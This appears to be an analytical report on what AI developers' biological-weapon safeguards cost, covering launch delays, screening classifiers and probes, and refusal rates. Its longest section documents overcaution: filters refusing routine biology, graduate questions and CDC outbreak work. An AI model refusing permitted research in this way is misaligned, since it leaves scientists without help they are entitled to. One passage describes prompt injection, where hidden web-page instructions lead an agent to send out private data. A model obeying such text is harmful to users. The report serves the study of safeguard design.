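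*ChatGPT agent* (2025), a page of OpenAI release notes, gives the date for Enterprise and Education customers. OpenAI gave no reason for making them wait, but it often releases features to some plans before others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that its tool for recording and summarising meetings, which has no obvious connection to biology, reached Team customers on June 4, Enterprise and Education on June 18, and Plus on July 16, 42 days after Team.

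The European release date of ChatGPT agent is harder to establish. OpenAI's launch post gave no reason for leaving out the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The Bridge Chronicle reported that access there was still pending after July 24 because of compliance and infrastructure work. However, the reviewer for BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) was in Europe and had already used the agent. Both accounts could be right if the reviewer was in a country outside the Economic Area, such as the UK.

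OpenAI's other products suggest that the biological tier had little to do with the European wait. Operator, the browser tool that came before ChatGPT agent, had no High designation. It reached countries including Australia, India and the UK by February 21, 2025, but did not reach the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland until March 13, which was 20 days later, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reported. That summer, OpenAI also withheld several connectors, which let ChatGPT read a user's files in other services, from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. GPT-5's reasoning model did carry the High safeguards, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 worldwide on August 7, without a delay for Europe.

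A separate worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page obeys them, for example by sending private data to the attacker. In response, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, let the agent's command-line tool fetch only images and certain datasets, and made the agent pause when a user stopped watching it work in an email or bank account. These measures made the product less useful on its first day, but OpenAI didn't say that they delayed the release.

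A delay before July 17 would be harder to see. OpenAI may have finished the agent and then held it while specialists tested the biological safeguards, but no public document gives the dates of that testing. The available evidence points towards a short delay, though it doesn't show how long. SecureBio's testers noticed the product's behaviour change during their assessment, which suggests that development and testing overlapped. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3. Obsolete also cited an April 2025 report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, which suggests it didn't usually wait long.

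### The postponements of gpt-oss

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on March 31, 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model. It postponed the launch twice. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* attributes the first postponement, in June, to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time. On July 11, Altman postponed the launch planned for the following week, saying that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model on August 5.

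The second postponement delayed the release by 18 to 22 days, assuming it would otherwise have launched between July 14 and July 18. This is the only delay among these releases that anyone can calculate from public dates.

OpenAI may have had a reason other than the one Altman stated, such as wanting to polish the model. It had openly said something similar in June, though, so it had little need to hide such a reason in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who had an interest in praising the model, called it "phenomenal" in July and said that the bar for an open release was high because "This one can't be deprecated."

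Competition is another possible reason for the postponement. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same week. OpenAI might have wanted time to improve on it and used safety as a respectable excuse. But competition also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the postponement as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models.

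The case for safety testing as a cause of gpt-oss's late launch is better documented. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI said it had begun its work on dangerous fine-tuning when preparing to train and release gpt-oss, so it didn't invent the testing in July to explain the delay. The company then asked outsiders to criticise its method. METR (2025) says that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine.

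Some of the resulting work was substantial. METR's reviewers concentrated on ProtocolQA, a test of finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If gpt-oss beat the experts there, the case for calling it High would be much stronger. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the data it used to make the model more dangerous.

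The 14-day window fits the length of the July postponement well, but METR doesn't date its review. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the best clue to the timing. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with a version of DeepSeek R1, the most capable open model at the time, so its assessment probably began before Kimi K2 appeared. OpenAI says that Kimi K2 and another Chinese model, Qwen 3 Thinking, came out "partway through our process" and that it then added them to its comparisons. The testing therefore started before the postponement, or at about the same time, and continued after it. Altman's explanation is probably true for most of those 18 to 22 days.

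The wait also made the release easier to defend. SecureBio found that the version of gpt-oss OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous generally did better than DeepSeek R1, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned in the same way. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. By August OpenAI could argue that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That argument would have been weaker in mid-July.

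OpenAI spent the gpt-oss delay establishing that the model was below its High capability threshold. It could leave that question open for ChatGPT agent because it had applied the higher safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had expected precautionary safeguards to avoid this kind of wait. The need to settle the question before release is probably why gpt-oss, which did not have the higher tier, had the most visible delay.

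### Estimates in days

| Release | What the company stated | Delay inferred from biological safeguards or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | no delay | 0 to 21 days, and certainly under about three months |
| ChatGPT agent, before July 17 | no delay | 0 to 21 days |
| ChatGPT agent, after July 17 | 4 to 7 days for Plus and Team, because of demand | 0 days |
| GPT-5 | no delay | probably 0 days, since the screening had been running since July 17 |
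| gpt-oss, June postponement | technical work | 0 days |
| gpt-oss, July postponement | safety tests, with no length given | up to 18 to 22 days |

The delay figure for gpt-oss is the most reliable, because OpenAI stated both the planned release week and the reason for the delay. It is still an upper limit, since other work may have filled some of the time. It also reflects testing of a model that never received the higher tier, so it doesn't count as a delay from activating one.

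The upper limit of 21 days for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent is a judgement based on the length of the gpt-oss postponement. It is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that repairing a classifier takes days to weeks. A delay near zero is more likely for both products, because both companies had prepared in advance. A longer delay to ChatGPT agent before July 17 is possible, and no public date rules it out.

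Internal records could replace these guesses. For Opus 4, the useful records would show when the model was otherwise ready to sell and when the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive approved the safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, they would show when the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation and every earlier launch date OpenAI had planned. If a planned launch came before the approval, the gap between them would be the longest delay the safeguards could have caused.

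The companies are unlikely to show outsiders their launch calendars voluntarily. METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the research paper because the company treats pre-release drafts as confidential. A lawsuit could force the companies to produce the calendars. A securities filing might mention a delay large enough to matter to investors, but a delay of three weeks or less could easily go unreported.

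## The computing cost of screening requests and answers

Unlike a launch delay, the cost of screening recurs with every request after a product goes on sale, because Anthropic and OpenAI both check conversations by running extra models alongside the one the customer is paying for. Anthropic's published figures for screening fell from 23.7% of the cost of running the main model in early 2025 to about 1% a year later. OpenAI has published one figure, up to 16%, which covers much more than biology. Some of these differences reflect better engineering, and others come only from each company's choice of denominator.

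### Where the cost comes from

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cost of running a trained model for users, known as inference cost, rises with the number of tokens. A token the model writes costs several times as much as one it reads.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Anthropic that uses three models. An input classifier reads the whole prompt, including any attached documents, and writes a single token, in effect a yes or no, that determines whether the main model starts to reply. An output classifier reads the reply as it appears and, after every token, updates its estimate of how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the reply.

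A classifier is separate from the main model, so it has to process the prompt again from the beginning, which takes more computation the larger the classifier is. Using an equally capable model to monitor every exchange could double the computing cost, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic therefore uses smaller models trained for this one job.

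Speed limits the size of the classifiers too. Users expect a reply to start quickly and appear word by word, and a large classifier might not keep up. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline, when no user is waiting. These can't block a reply, but they help the company find jailbreaks that got through. The 23.7% figure leaves out this offline work, and nothing in Anthropic's later figures indicates that they include it. The 23.7% figure also leaves out the computing used to build a classifier. To build one, Anthropic has other models write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then translate and rephrase them.

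### The 23.7% estimate

Anthropic estimated the 23.7% from prices and did not measure it on its hardware. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens, and applied the prices that Anthropic charged outside customers. The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Both classifiers were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, at $0.80 and $4. For the average exchange, those prices give the following:

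| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19,323 | 607 | 6.71 cents |
| Input classifier | 19,323 | 1 | 1.55 cents |
| Output classifier | 607 | 0 | 0.05 cents |

The classifiers cost 1.60 cents together, or 23.8% of 6.71 cents, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

The overhead depends heavily on how long prompts are relative to replies. The average prompt was more than 30 times as long as the reply, so nearly all the classifier cost came from rereading prompts. Having Haiku read a token costs about 27% as much as having Sonnet read it, but only about 5% as much as having Sonnet write it. The overhead would therefore approach 27% for a customer who uploads long documents and gets short answers, and 5% for one who asks short questions and gets long answers.

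List prices are also an imperfect guide to cost because they include a profit margin, which may differ between Sonnet and Haiku. To simplify the calculation, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the output classifier reads each finished reply once, although the real one has to check the reply while the main model is still writing it.

The first prototype needed much more computing because its classifiers were as large as the Sonnet model they guarded. Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it took a lot of computing to run but gives no figure. By the same arithmetic, the classifiers added about 89% more computing. Classifiers of that size that also wrote out their reasoning before each verdict would have added about 100%.

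Switching to Haiku cut that computing cost by almost three-quarters. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers are generally harder to get past, but here better training made up for the smaller model's disadvantage, at least on a sample of attacks that testers had already tried against the prototype.

### The overhead at launch

In February 2025, Anthropic had already called the 23.7% overhead "moderate", so its use of the same word at launch doesn't show that the overhead had fallen.

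After its public jailbreaking contest, Anthropic switched to smaller classifiers and set a lower target for false positives. Only the smaller classifiers save much computing. A classifier reads the same text whether it blocks one request in a hundred or one in a thousand, so the lower target mostly helps users whose requests would have been wrongly blocked.

The launch system was probably close to one that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later called Anthropic's "last generation". That system screened requests with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and replies with a smaller internal model. The paper reports tests of it on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had also used to test its ASL-3 classifiers before the launch.

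List prices suggest that the overhead of such a system would be low on Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, five times as much as 3.5 Sonnet. The average exchange above would therefore cost 33.5 cents on Opus 4. The classifiers would still cost at most 1.6 cents, an overhead of about 4.8%, compared with 24% on 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifiers add a smaller percentage because the model itself costs more.

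But 4.8% is probably too low. At list prices, reading the replies is only 3% of the classifier bill, yet Cunningham and colleagues found that checking them with a Haiku-sized model instead of the smaller one raised the cost of the whole screening system by about 50%. Checking a reply repeatedly while the main model writes it presumably costs far more than reading it once at the end. Opus may also have a higher profit margin than Haiku, in which case the classifiers take a larger share of the real computing than of the list price.

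### Amodei's 5%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the first figure for products in use in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the classifiers against biological weapons "measurably" raise the cost of serving Anthropic's models and are "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some of them.

Amodei did not name the models or explain how the company calculated the number. "Total" inference costs presumably include the classifiers. If so, 5% of the total means the company spends 5 cents on screening for every 95 cents on the main model, an overhead of 5.3%. The difference between the share and the overhead is small here, but it grows with the share.

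By then the ASL-3 protections also covered Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, according to Amodei. Sonnet 4.5 had the same list price as 3.5 Sonnet, so the classifiers of early 2025 would have added roughly a quarter to its cost on the same kind of traffic. As the tier spread to cheaper models, Anthropic had a stronger reason to make screening cheaper.

### Two stages instead of one

Judging prompts and replies separately had left weaknesses, so Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt. The new classifier was harder to get past but increased the computing needed for screening by half.

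They then put a cheaper classifier in front of an expensive one. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much to run and reads every exchange. It passes about 10% of them on to the expensive classifier, which makes the final decision. If the expensive classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average exchange costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

so the pair costs less than half as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the bill, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

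The design works because if the first classifier wrongly flags a request, the only result is a second check. If that classifier refused requests itself, it would need to be accurate enough not to annoy thousands of ordinary users. Since it only passes them on, Anthropic can use a weaker model and set it to flag requests more readily.

Having the cheap classifier pass on fewer exchanges would save little. Cutting the share from 10% to 5% would lower the average cost by about 12%, from 0.43 to 0.38. Most of the cost comes from the cheap classifier itself, which reads every exchange, so a large further saving had to come from reducing that cost.

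The two-stage system's computing cost was 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's, but only part of the saving came from adding a first stage. A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and more efficient software had already cut the computing cost of the second-stage classifier by a factor of about three. Adding the first-stage classifier should have cut the cost by a further factor of 2.3, for a total of 6.9, but the published total implies a further factor of only 1.8. Rounding in the published inputs may explain some of the gap, and the exchanges that reach the second stage may also be longer than average.

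### Probes

The next step was to stop running a separate model on every exchange. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token and normally then discards. A probe is a very small classifier that takes activations as input. Because the main model has already done most of the computation by reading the text, the probe adds only a little arithmetic.

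Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the separate 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The gap is smaller when measured in time, but still large. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) includes timings on a single consumer graphics card. Separate safety classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds, while a probe that reused the main model's computation added 4 milliseconds.

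In Anthropic's new system a probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the judgements of both. With the probe costing almost nothing, the average cost is about 0.055 of the expensive classifier's price. That is about 8 times less than 0.43, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving. Their overall comparison sets the cost of the older pair of classifiers at 100:

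| System | Relative cost | What reads everything | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | both classifiers | none |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | the exchange classifier | none |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | a cheap classifier | about 10% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | a probe | about 5.5% |

Anthropic emphasised that the new system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. It uses about 1/29 of the compute of the older pair of classifiers, which is probably closer to what guarded Opus 4 in May 2025.

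Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* projects an overhead of about 1% for the new system "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The company had tested the system for a month on real traffic to a different model, Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live product. Amodei's 5% figure, also from January 2026, doesn't conflict with this projection because it describes what Anthropic was paying at the time, while the 1% is for a system it had only just finished testing.

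The 1% figure can also be used to estimate the overhead at launch. If a system that needs 3.5 units of computing adds about 1% to Opus 4, the older pair, which needs 100, would add about 29%. The list-price method gave 4.8%. Both figures are estimates, and the 29% would move by many points with small changes in the rounded "roughly 1%". The best available range for Opus 4 in May 2025 is about 5% to 30%, and the upper half is more plausible because the list-price method leaves out the computing needed to check replies as they appear. Scaling from the 1% in the same way gives about 8% for the two-stage system. That is not far from Amodei's 5%, so Anthropic may have been running something like it by the end of 2025.

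Google DeepMind has found similar savings, though its probes screen for help with cyberattacks and process only prompts. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The probe decided the clear cases and left the uncertain ones to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, and should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. They also report a combination that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which suggests it sent only about 2% of prompts to Flash.

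A developer has to train a new probe for each model it guards. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts cost over ten times as much as training on short ones, so they designed a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Probes also stop saving computing if they can't use the main model's activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested a workaround in which a second, 32-billion-parameter model rereads the conversation and the probe uses that model's activations. This requires a full reading by a large model, which probes are meant to avoid. Anthropic and Google run their own models, so they can use probes without the extra reading, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't.

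### OpenAI's two monitors

OpenAI also used two stages for ChatGPT agent, but its first stage sorts text by topic, whereas Anthropic's lightweight classifier looks for signs of misuse. As OpenAI describes it, a fast classifier decides only whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model works out which category of biological threat the reply falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it.

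The cost of OpenAI's system therefore depends on the share of its traffic that is about biology, which OpenAI hasn't published. If 2% of exchanges went to the reasoning model, and each check cost half as much as the reply it covered, the checks would add 1% to the cost of the product, plus the cost of the fast classifier. If the agent served mostly biologists, the same monitors would cost many times more.

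The reasoning model is an expensive monitor because it writes out its reasoning before it decides, and the tokens it writes cost more than the tokens it reads. ChatGPT agent also gives the monitors more to read than a chatbot would, because the system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, and one request can involve many tool calls. But the agent's own work is also expensive, which keeps down the percentage that monitoring adds to the cost.

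OpenAI published its only percentage three months later, writing in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the share of total compute devoted to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that applies written policies to text or images, did this work. OpenAI uses it for biology in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and also for self-harm, image generation and the video model Sora 2. For images and video, it checks the output step by step while the model is producing it. That seems likely to take a lot of compute, so the 16% may well come from an image or video product.

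The figure also applies to the period around a launch. OpenAI often starts a new product with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. To save computing, it uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. In some cases it runs the check in the background while the user gets the answer, which reduces the wait but not the computing.

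If the launches OpenAI was referring to included ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biological safety reasoning used at most 16% of the compute in either. The real share is probably far lower, because the tool also covers other subjects and most users never ask about biology. The 16% excludes the small classifiers that read everything, and in Anthropic's two-stage system the equivalent classifier accounted for most of the screening compute.

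### Why the percentages don't form a trend

Set side by side, the four published percentages have little in common:

| Figure | Work counted | Divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7%, Sharma and colleagues | two classifiers for chemical weapons | cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | list prices and 1,000 exchanges |
| up to 16%, OpenAI | safety reasoning on all subjects | total compute in some launches | company statement |
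| close to 5%, Amodei | classifiers for biological weapons | total inference costs of some models | chief executive's statement |
| about 1%, Anthropic | a probe and one classifier | computing for Claude Opus 4 | projection |

Anthropic's three figures, 24%, 5% and 1%, are hard to compare directly. The 24% applies to a model that cost a fifth as much as Opus 4, so part of the apparent fall to 5% may only reflect measuring screening against more expensive models. The step from 5% to 1% is better evidence of progress because Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems with each other and found large savings, but nobody outside Anthropic knows which models Amodei meant.

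Comparing the two companies is even harder. If OpenAI's "total compute" means only the computing used to serve the product, including screening, then 16% of the total is a 19% overhead on the other 84%. If it includes anything else, such as testing before launch, the overhead on serving would be different. Neither company has published the cost of its biological screening per million tokens of traffic, which is the number needed to compare them.

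The percentages also don't account for the screening both companies already did below the higher tier, so they may slightly overstate what activation added.

### Costs in 2026

Probes reduced the computing needed for each check, but developers have since begun checking more. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had added monitoring to every use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gave no percentage. These monitors check for bad behavior by the model itself and are separate from the biological safeguards of 2025. Their addition suggests that OpenAI will accept a noticeable increase in computing for safety even when no rule about biology requires it.

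Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, argue that ordinary AI chips are badly suited to screening. For every token, such a chip has to run through its layers of software and hardware and read the whole model in from memory, and a verdict is too short to spread that work across a batch of users. On a current Nvidia chip, a small model took about 27 milliseconds to write one verdict and 107 milliseconds to run four checks on a long answer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for small models like these. They estimate that it would use about 300 times less energy per verdict, but the estimate comes from simulations, and nobody has made the chip yet. The Nvidia chip wrote about seven times as many tokens per second in total when it served twelve users at once, so a large developer that can screen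 many conversations together probably wastes less computing capacity than the chip did in the single-user test.

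## Legitimate users blocked and access restricted

Developers pay for the computing that screening uses, but blocking harmless requests mostly hurts users. According to Anthropic's published figures, classifiers refuse between one in 2,800 and one in 260 ordinary requests, depending on the system and how the company counted. The few people who ask a chatbot about virology are refused far more often than average. Both companies also restrict some biology on purpose, so refusing a researcher isn't always a mistake.

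### Two refusal rates that measure different things

In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their improved classifiers raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They compared the model with and without classifiers on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, so the rise amounts to about 19 conversations. That was too few to be statistically significant, and the true increase could have been zero or noticeably larger. The figure excludes requests Claude would have refused without classifiers.

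The newer figure, 0.05%, is a flag rate, the share of queries that Cunningham and colleagues found Anthropic's probe-based system would have refused during its trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It includes dangerous requests and requests the model would have declined anyway. Anthropic nevertheless described it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", in effect treating every flag as a mistake. If anything, this makes the system look worse than it was, because the share of traffic wrongly refused can't be higher than 0.05%.

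A round number, chosen only for illustration, shows the scale. At 10 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.38% would mean 38,000 refusals, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues also measured three systems that came between those two:

| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Research system, February 2025 | 0.38 points above an unguarded model | 38,000 |
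| Separate input and output classifiers ("last generation") | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 5,000 |

Anthropic advertised that its newest system cut refusals by 87%, which is correct compared with the research system. Compared with the last generation, the drop is about a third. The newest system also refuses nearly 40% more than the two-stage system did, but it takes much less compute to run and is harder to break, so the company seems to have accepted a few more refusals in exchange.

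The last-generation rate of 0.073% is probably the best guide to what customers of Claude Opus 4 experienced in May 2025. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 that September, it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since releasing Opus 4. If the tenfold cut started from 0.38%, the rate was 0.038% in September and 0.076% in May, close to the measured rate. Both the measured and the inferred May rates imply seven or eight refusals in every 10,000 exchanges at launch, although the inferred rate depends on the 0.38%, which was a rough estimate.

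A low average also depends on the developer, which decides how high a classifier's score must be before it blocks anything. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. A stricter cut-off would have stopped more attacks but also blocked more legitimate requests.

### Why the average misleads

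Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested how much hazardous biology content its classifiers would block. They blocked 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. They also blocked every item from Anthropic's own trial on planning an attack. An item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or a sample answer.

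Anthropic wanted these refusal rates to be high, so they aren't error rates. It did not expect to reach 100%, because the two public tests leave out the most dangerous material. But working virologists ask questions much like those in the virology test for legitimate reasons, and Opus 4 would refuse to help them with roughly 72.3% of their practical questions.

Anthropic has published one error rate for advanced biology, from a test of how quickly it could repair its classifiers after someone discovered a new jailbreak. It had models write many variations on known attacks and trained the classifiers on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifiers also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, a benchmark of difficult graduate-level science questions, up from 17.9%. They had probably become more likely to flag advanced biology in general.

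GPQA has only about a hundred biology questions, so the rise may reflect only three or four of them. Anthropic also expected to be able to reverse it by training on more harmless examples of advanced biology. The rate before the repair matters more than the rise, because the classifiers in this test were already wrongly blocking more than one in six graduate biology questions.

The low average refusal rate and the high rate for biologists are compatible. If 40,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges were graduate-level biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 17.9% of those and none of the other 99.6% of exchanges, they would block about 7,200 exchanges a day. That is 0.07% of all traffic, which matches the estimate for Opus 4 at launch.

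At the average refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who asks 20 questions a day would be refused about once in a hundred days, while a biologist who asks 20 GPQA-style questions a day would be refused three or four times a day. Biologists also ask Claude to fix code and draft emails, which lowers their refusal rate, but they are most likely to be refused on the questions where they need an expert answer.

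Cheaper screening may slightly increase the share of refusals that fall on harmless scientific requests. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe, the cheaper method, and a separate classifier to the same overall refusal rate, the probe flagged more of these requests. Their production system also uses a second classifier before it refuses a request, which should correct some of these errors.

OpenAI ran its own tests of the two monitors on ChatGPT agent. It reports that the reasoning model that makes the final decision caught 83.8% of dangerous content (its recall), and that 64.7% of the content it flagged was dangerous (its precision). About 35 of every 100 items it flagged were therefore safe. OpenAI had deliberately favoured recall over precision.

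The monitor probably makes fewer mistakes per request in normal use than in the test, which used deliberately difficult material, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier monitor. But a larger share of its flags could still be wrong, because dangerous requests are so rare. If 100 out of 100,000 ordinary biology exchanges were dangerous, the monitor would catch 84 of them. If it also wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the others, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and only about one flag in seven would be correct.

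Google reported a similar side effect when it launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. It said the model was more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse harmless requests, but gave no details. The comparison covered requests of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in refusals came from the added protections against weapons.

### What affected users report

Most of the public evidence from users consists of individual complaints made in 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many legitimate users its biological safeguards blocked in 2025, and there appears to be no survey of life scientists from that year.

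Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer of American Wetware, said that his daily experience of using frontier AI for his work in May 2026 was "one of frustration". LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which includes his remark, tests how AI models handle biological research tasks. Its benchmark has 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a biological hazard. The testers ran 16 combinations of a model and the software around it, which refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

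Many of the combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards. This is a more serious criticism than a high error rate, because it suggests that the refusals in these cases did little to separate researchers from attackers. Most of the refusals came from company filters that acted before the model began reasoning about the task. Models that had room to reason showed some potential to spot more of the real threats.

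Two facts weaken the result somewhat. The testers designed the hazardous tasks to look innocent, which is the hardest case for any filter, and LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it would benefit from looser limits. But SecureBio, a non-profit that helped both Anthropic and OpenAI test for dangerous capabilities, accepts that the problem is real. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes most use of AI in biology as legitimate and introduces a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones.

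In perhaps the most worrying case, The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. A smaller example is *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum prompted by the writer's difficulty getting help with vaccine design. Neither case shows how often legitimate users are blocked.

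According to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users of Anthropic's coding tool also complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that a new classifier was flagging ordinary software conversations, cybersecurity teaching material and computational structural biology work. The classifier enforces Anthropic's whole usage policy, and most of these complaints are unrelated to biological weapons. Only the structural biology cases could plausibly be attributed to the higher safeguard tier.

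Anthropic acknowledges that it refuses some legitimate requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, said it accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. She was responding to scientists who had shared conversations in which leading chatbots gave them dangerous biological guidance. The companies faced complaints about both too few and too many refusals, and changing the cut-off to satisfy one group would have upset the other.

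### Sending blocked users to a weaker model

A refusal disrupts the user less if another model can answer. When Anthropic extended ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5, it let users continue with the older Sonnet 4, which remained under ASL-2, if the filters interrupted their chats. Anthropic warned chat users in a help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, that the filters might flag normal content while it refined them.

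Developers who build products on Claude had to do more of the work of handling blocked requests themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* recommends that customers using its application programming interface (API) detect blocked requests, retry them automatically on Sonnet 4, and keep a log to find patterns in the false positives. The code isn't difficult, but every affected customer has to write and maintain it. Customers' own users may also notice that some answers are worse than others.

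On the same page, Anthropic said it had designed the filters to prevent "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows", and did not intend them to block general science, education or commonly available information. This is hard to reconcile with a system that blocked about 18% of graduate biology questions in one of the company's own tests. Anthropic may have intended the filters to be narrow but built classifiers too crude to achieve this.

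In September 2025, Anthropic also defended the ASL-3 measures as "narrowly focused" and noted that the laboratory software company Benchling and the research tool Biomni were using Claude for biological work (Anthropic, 2025). These examples show that life-science companies still found Claude useful, but they are weaker evidence about the classifiers, because a company could have been using Sonnet 4, which didn't have them.

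In 2026 Anthropic temporarily abandoned the narrow approach. It launched its new top model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to the less capable Opus 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, 2026, Anthropic explained that it chose a very broad classifier so that customers in other fields could use the model immediately, rather than wait weeks or months for better safeguards.

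Anthropic therefore avoided a delay by blocking broadly. Biologists got worse answers so that programmers, lawyers and everyone else didn't have to wait. This probably suits the company, since a delay holds up sales to all customers and a broad block affects a minority. So a short delay is not evidence that a safeguard has few drawbacks.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training data, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless uses. In its tests, the number of biology queries diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. This implies that a few weeks later the company was willing to let Fable 5 answer about six in seven of the queries it had been diverting. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most.

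Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still passed on questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It reasoned that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* judged the change a careful bet on a tension the whole industry faces.

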